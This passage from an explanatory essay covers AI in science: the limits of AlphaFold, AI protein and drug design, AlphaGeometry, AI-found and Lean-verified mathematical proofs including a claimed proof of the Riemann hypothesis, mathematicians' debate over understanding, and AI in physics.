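Researchers have used the predictions in work towards a malaria vaccine and hardier crops, as Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*. In the 2024 round of CASP, an assessor also used predictions to suggest corrections to three experimental structures.

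### How much of the problem is solved

Moult said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction. DeepMind seems to have agreed, since by August 2026 it had dissolved the AlphaFold team, and Jumper had announced that he was leaving for Anthropic. But Moult told Randolph that "a whole string of these problems" remained. The 2024 CASP results, as Kryshtafovych and colleagues summarise them, show which:

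| Task | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | For most, about as close as measurement error allows |
| Several proteins bound together | Average score for contacts of about 0.8 out of 1 |
| Antibodies bound to their targets | Poor for three of eight targets |
| Molecules with several distinct shapes | Accurate new shapes for one of ten targets |
| RNA without a similar known structure | Almost always poor |

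The claim that the problem is solved is therefore fair for most single proteins with a stable shape. Even for these, AlphaFold 2 relies on related sequences as well as the protein's own, and its accuracy drops sharply with fewer than about 30 related sequences.

Many proteins change shape as they work. Cereblon, which helps cells mark other proteins for destruction, is open when empty and closes when certain drugs bind to it, but the 2024 version of AlphaFold predicts the closed form in both cases. Running the program repeatedly with different random numbers doesn't reproduce the range of shapes a protein takes in solution. Other proteins, or long stretches of them, have no stable shape. These proteins and stretches hardly affect CASP's scores, since laboratories can only submit structures they can measure.

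Mutations are difficult for a related reason. In a protein of 300 amino acids with 1,000 relatives, a single mutation changes only about one of the 300,000 letters in the aligned sequences. AlphaFold 2 therefore tends to predict nearly the same shape, even if the mutation would stop the real protein from folding. Still, in 2022 several groups at CASP correctly predicted an unfamiliar rearrangement caused by one mutation. DeepMind's separate system, AlphaMissense, estimates how likely a mutation is to cause disease but doesn't predict the new shape.

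AlphaFold 2 also leaves the folding process unexplained. Its 192 intermediate structures record steps in a calculation, though they look like a film of a protein folding. Unlike a real protein, the modeled one starts with all its amino acids at one point and may come apart and rejoin on the way to its final shape.

### Prediction without explanation

AlphaFold has raised what Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) calls "deep questions about why we do science". Some scientists object that a solution to the folding problem should explain why a protein takes the shape it does. Lupas and his co-authors too quickly dismiss this objection as semantics. At CASP in 2020, AlphaFold 2 accurately predicted a site that binds zinc, although the program does not model zinc atoms. It has also predicted proteins that fold only around a haem group, the iron-containing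 part of haemoglobin, without being given the haem. These results are impressive, but a physical explanation would have to include the zinc or the haem. AlphaFold 2 can leave out part of the cause because its training examples already show the effect, so its prediction doesn't help a biologist who wants to know what would happen without the zinc.

One reply is that the network has learned some of the physics. For instance, it positions hydrogen bonds well, although nobody gave it a formula for them. Another is that structures measured by crystallography don't explain folding either, and nobody values crystallography less for that. Biologists mostly want a structure in order to explain something else, such as how an enzyme speeds up a reaction, and AlphaFold quickly gives them a starting point for that explanation. This second reply is persuasive for most of biology, but anyone who makes it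 concedes that AlphaFold has not explained folding.

Lupas and his colleagues go further and suspect that the problem was too hard for the human mind. Fifty years of failure is weak evidence for that, especially since people used their knowledge of geometry and evolution to design the network that succeeded.

### Designing new proteins

Baker's work is in some ways a better test of understanding. His 2003 protein, Top7, began as a sketch of a new fold. Rosetta then alternated between choosing amino acids to lower the energy of a fixed backbone and adjusting the backbone to lower the energy of a fixed sequence. When the group made the 93-amino-acid protein, its measured structure differed from the design by only about 1.2 Å. People had written Rosetta's energy formula, partly from physics and partly from statistics on known proteins, so the result supported their account of what holds a protein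 together.

Neural networks have since made protein design much easier, though the process is harder to interpret. RFdiffusion, which Baker's group published in 2023, starts from randomly placed amino acids and removes the randomness step by step until a plausible backbone is left. A second network proposes sequences for that backbone, and AlphaFold 2 is used to check whether each is likely to fold as intended. AlphaFold 2 often does this successfully without related sequences, so it can't depend entirely on evolutionary clues. However, designed proteins tend to be unusually regular and stable, which may make their structures easier to predict.

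*New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes ESMFold2, a newer system from the biomedical institute Biohub. Its developers designed antibodies and other proteins to bind to targets involved in cancer and immune conditions, and a high proportion worked in the laboratory. They have also released 1.1 billion predicted structures. Martin Steinegger, a co-author of AlphaFold 2, wonders how well the system handles proteins very unlike known ones, which were a weakness of an earlier version.

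### AlphaFold 3 and drug molecules

AlphaFold 3 extended prediction to proteins together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules, which include most drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes how a process like RFdiffusion's replaced the structure module. In training, the program shifts atoms at random and the network learns to put them back. It learns the local chemistry from small shifts and the overall arrangement from large ones. To predict a structure, the network starts with atoms in random positions and moves them into place.

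AlphaFold 3 handles almost any molecule, but it can predict ordered structures for regions that have none. The developers reduced this problem by training it partly on predictions from an earlier version of AlphaFold, which shows such regions as loose loops. In a test on 428 proteins with small molecules bound to them, AlphaFold 3 did much better than the standard docking programs, though 4.4 per cent of its predictions included a molecule, or part of one, in mirror-image form.

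The 2024 round of CASP used data from drug companies. AlphaFold 3's median error in placing a molecule was just over 1 Å, so roughly half its predictions were good enough for a chemist deciding what to make next. Predictions of how strongly the molecules bind were much worse. They ranked about 71 per cent of pairs correctly (a Kendall's τ of 0.42), compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The groups did no better when the organisers gave them the measured structures, so inaccurate structures cannot have been the main obstacle.

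Some of these results are already out of date. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery, reported that its system had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test with unfamiliar proteins and molecules. Biohub reports that ESMFold2 also outperforms AlphaFold 3, including on antibodies.

Progress towards medicines has been slower. In November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) raised $5 billion and reported positive preclinical results, but its first drugs had not yet entered human trials. No drug discovered or designed with AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval, zasocitinib, is due for a decision in early 2027. Its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, so people disagree about whether it counts as an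 AI drug.

Only six or seven in every 100 drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases, according to the agency's rough figures. A more accurate structure can help chemists find a molecule that binds well, but even a drug that binds perfectly will fail if its target has little to do with the disease.

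## AI in mathematics and theoretical physics

AI has advanced much faster in mathematics than in medicine, partly because a drug has to get through years of human trials, whereas a theorem needs only a valid proof, which a computer can check. In January 2024 Google DeepMind made news with a program that solved geometry problems written for school pupils. In November 2026 a mathematician working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics.

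### AlphaGeometry

The 2024 program was AlphaGeometry, very probably the subject of *Le Monde*'s article that month on AI in mathematics. An engine applied fixed rules of geometry to the given facts until it could deduce nothing more. If the proof was still incomplete, a language model (a neural network that continues a text, here a description of the figure) proposed an extra point or line, and the engine tried again. This repeated until the proof was complete or time ran out.

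Suppose that triangle ABC has equal sides AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The language model might add D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have the same three side lengths, because AB = AC, BD = CD and they share AD. They are therefore congruent, so the angles at B and C are equal. D does not appear in the problem, and no rule of geometry determines which of the infinitely many possible points to add.

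Few human proofs existed in a form the program could use, so Trinh, Wu and colleagues generated training examples by computer, as they describe in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024). Their software drew random figures, deduced everything it could about them and traced each conclusion back to the facts behind it. When a proof used a point that the theorem itself didn't need, like D, the language model could learn from it which points are worth adding. The software produced about 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which used added points or lines. Unlike AlphaFold 2, AlphaGeometry could do without outside data, because the engine made only valid deductions.

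AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The best earlier method, which converts geometry into algebra, solved 10, and an average gold medallist would have solved about 26. AlphaGeometry's deduction engine solved 14 on its own, so the other 11 depended on the language model's suggestions.

This result warranted caution because AlphaGeometry worked in a specialised language that couldn't express about a quarter of the olympiad's geometry problems. Contestants also know that every problem has a fairly short solution, an assurance mathematicians don't have when they work on an open question, so discovering new mathematics looked much harder.

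### A new result about points in the plane

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid is a good start. The obvious choice is to make neighbouring points one unit apart, but we can also shrink the grid so that some longer distance becomes the unit:

| Distance in grid steps | Example | Pairs in a 10 × 10 grid | Pairs in a 100 × 100 grid |
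|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One step across | 180 | 19,800 |
| √5 | 1 across, 2 up (a knight's move in chess) | 288 | 38,808 |
| √65 | 1 across, 8 up, or 4 across, 7 up | 144 | 72,144 |

For a well-chosen distance, the number of pairs per point grows with the size of the grid, but more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, but in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found arrangements that do. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

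This was new mathematics by any ordinary standard. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers, who pointed out that the model used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" but thinks no human should get credit for the solution. Mathematicians build on other people's work too, so relying on it hardly makes the result less new.

### What Lean checks

People can read and check a proof of moderate length. For longer ones, mathematicians increasingly use formal proofs, which they or an AI write in a language such as Lean. A Lean proof includes the steps that an ordinary proof leaves for specialists to fill in, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against a few basic rules. If an AI wrote the proof and made a mistake, the kernel rejects it.

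Lean users also share Mathlib, a library of definitions and proved theorems. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that anything added to it remains available to later researchers, so Lean gets easier and faster to use as more people contribute.

Lean's kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. The equation (a − b) + b = a looks true but is false for a = 3 and b = 5, because the left side is 5. Someone who forgets this convention could give a valid proof of a different theorem from the one they intended.

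A proof in Lean may also differ from the written proof published with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. As Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, they argue that a successful check of an AI's Lean translation may establish nothing about the written proof.

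### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ and so on. Leonhard Euler showed that this sum equals a product with one factor for each prime, so the function is connected to how the primes are distributed. Bernhard Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and in 1859 Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

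In 1976, Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x (for x of at least 2,657) differs from a standard estimate by less than √x ln x / (8π). For x equal to a trillion, this allows an error of about 1.1 million in a count of 37.6 billion, and the actual error is 38,263.

In August 2026 the hypothesis still seemed out of reach. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had made any progress on it. Anthropic's model Claude had proved only a related result, which Anthropic called an unintended by-product of a request to work on the hypothesis.

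On 20 November Levent Alpöge, one of the Anthropic mathematicians who had examined the August result, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and no paper came with it. According to Torres, Alpöge had guided Claude through months of repeated attempts. OpenAI had obtained most of the hundreds of results it released in October from a single prompt each, so those results are stronger evidence that AI can do mathematics without an expert.

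Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any AI-written proof in Lean. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four the day after the release:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
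| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same raw proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical |
| Could a flaw in Lean have let a false proof through? | Several independently written checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with a proof of their own reliability |

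Anyone who knows what the zeta function is can understand Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. It states that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one by convention.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean users can leave a gap in a proof to fill in later, but any such gap would have appeared as an extra axiom. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, but other people obtained the same results and Anthropic didn't write the independent checkers. The proof is therefore correct, with more certainty than human reviewers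 can offer for a long paper. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. A specialist had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil reported that several people had found problems in it with the help of AI models.

### A proof that nobody has read

One of the independent checkers got through the whole Riemann proof in under 28 minutes. The written version is more than 250,000 pages long, according to a statement by Alpöge quoted in Harrison Dupré (2026), *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. A person reading 20 pages a day would need 34 years to finish it.

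Alpöge posted a four-page note outlining the argument, but specialists could not understand it. One told Quanta Magazine that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three results from that day by how well people have understood them, and puts this one last. At first look, the argument seems to draw on the full power of arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a vast set of links between number theory and the mathematics of symmetry.

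The number of lines is a poor guide to how hard the proof will be to understand. Anthropic also had Claude write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days and came to 13 million lines. Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor had completed the human proof in the 1990s in two papers totalling about 130 pages, though these relied on a great deal of earlier work. Most of the 17 million lines in the Riemann hypothesis proof may likewise be routine or already known. But mathematicians understood the proof of Fermat's theorem long before Claude put it into Lean, whereas they have to find the main ideas of the Riemann proof in the code or get them from Alpöge and Claude.

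A Lean proof contains every step of the reasoning, whereas AlphaFold 2 can leave out part of what causes a protein's shape. But a mathematician wants to know which few steps matter and whether they would work on other problems, and Lean's kernel does not need that information to check the proof.

David Holmes, one of the mathematicians behind the Leiden Declaration on AI in mathematics, told Quanta Magazine that authorship has always combined several roles, such as having the idea, taking responsibility for mistakes and answering questions. He doesn't think a language model can fill all of them. OpenAI now signs its mathematical papers as a company, and Anthropic has listed Claude as an author. Hexagon, a new website for mathematical papers, requires contributors to disclose how much of a paper they understand.

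### Solving and understanding

Mathematicians were already arguing about this before Alpöge's announcement. On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration. Tao (2026) posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, and *Le Monde* ran a French version in its opinion section on 11 September. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

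The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of a new idea. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the idea until students could learn it from a textbook. An AI company looking for a benchmark can stop once it has the solution. The medallists fear that ideas nobody develops will never become part of mathematics. They also worry about students, who learn by working on problems.

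In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) gives a good example of this kind of learning. He recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. The theorem implies that no two positive cubes add up to another cube, so he looked at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between these are 12, 18 and 24, and the differences between those are 6 and 6. He found that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always leads to the constant n! (3! = 6 for cubes). That got him no closer to proving the theorem, but he understood polynomials much better when he came to study them.

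Gowers declined because he thinks mathematicians have different goals. Some want to understand and see problems as a means to that, while others want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps. He worries that the declaration treats the second group's priorities as wrong. The medallist Peter Scholze seems to think all mathematicians share the same goal. Universiteit Leiden (2026) quotes him as saying that mathematical research aims at "human understanding of mathematics".

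Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a more direct challenge from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. Nguyen agrees that understanding is what makes mathematics valuable, but argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up thousands of pages, more than one person can fully absorb. A verified machine proof adds to what mathematicians can use, and they can work out later which parts are worth understanding.

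Nguyen's employer competes in this field, but the Riemann proof supports Nguyen's point. Schoenfeld's bound on the primes had been conditional on the Riemann hypothesis for 50 years. The proof made the bound an unconditional theorem, along with every other result that had assumed the hypothesis, even though nobody could explain the proof. Nguyen's comparison with satellite navigation, which made the old skill of finding longitude unnecessary, is less convincing. A number theorist usually wants to know why the zeros lie on a line, whereas a sailor only wants to know where the ship is.

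The dispute is therefore mostly about whether anyone will digest AI's proofs. Universities have long given more credit for proving a theorem first than for explaining it well. M. Levent Doğan, the other respondent in Proofs and Prompts, finds it strange that mathematicians built institutions to reward output and now blame machines for producing it so efficiently. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation", comparable to the credit given for new proofs. Neither Doğan's criticism nor Sanderson's proposal requires AI to stop solving problems.

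Tao (2026) gave an example of the danger on 3 September. Mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow of an idealised fluid can blow up, that is, stop being smooth after a finite time. Tao feared that an AI solution would "contaminate" the problem as a source of further advances. The results of 20 November only partly bear out this fear. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu used AI heavily to prove that blow-up can occur in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and still wrote a proof that people can read. For the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity, Alpöge and Buckmaster constructed an approximate solution numerically and then proved that an exact one lies close to it. Their strategy is clear, but the paper needs more work. How much people can learn from an AI proof evidently depends a good deal on what its human authors do with it.

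### Calculations and measurements in physics

Even a fully understood proof of blow-up would change little in applied physics. Tao notes that engineers and forecasters already know from experience how far they can trust their fluid simulations. Physicists need the answer to a particular calculation more often than they need a proof.

Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *TheoPhysEval*, with 50 research calculations in theoretical physics. The answers were unpublished, so a model couldn't have memorised them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation. Each would typically take a leading expert up to about a day. Some of the model's answers looked wrong until the researchers found mistakes in the human solutions.

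The test covers only part of a theorist's work. Somebody had already chosen each question and stated it precisely, and the score depends on the final answer, not the reasoning. Fifty problems is also a small sample, so a model with a true success rate of 90 per cent could occasionally score 49. Even so, a calculation that takes an expert a day is substantial, and few experts would get 49 out of 50.

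In experimental physics, AI more often helps to extract a signal from data. The neutrino image of the Milky Way that the Nobel committee mentioned is a well-documented case. IceCube, a detector at the South Pole, has more than 5,000 light sensors in a cubic kilometre of ice. Neutrinos are particles that pass through almost everything, but occasionally one hits an atom in the ice and causes a flash. Some flashes form long tracks that point back towards the source. Others are roughly round, which makes the neutrino's direction much harder to work out, but they are easier to tell apart from flashes caused by the particles that constantly rain down from the atmosphere.

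The IceCube Collaboration (2023), in *Observation of high-energy neutrinos from the Galactic plane*, trained neural networks on simulated flashes to pick out the round ones and estimate their directions. The networks found about 60,000 events in ten years of data, more than 20 times as many as an earlier selection. Most came from the atmosphere, but there was an excess along the Milky Way. The physicists repeatedly shuffled the events' positions around the sky and found that chance would produce such an excess about three times in a million. They didn't need to know how the networks reached each estimate, because errors unrelated to the Milky Way would have blurred the excess rather than created it.
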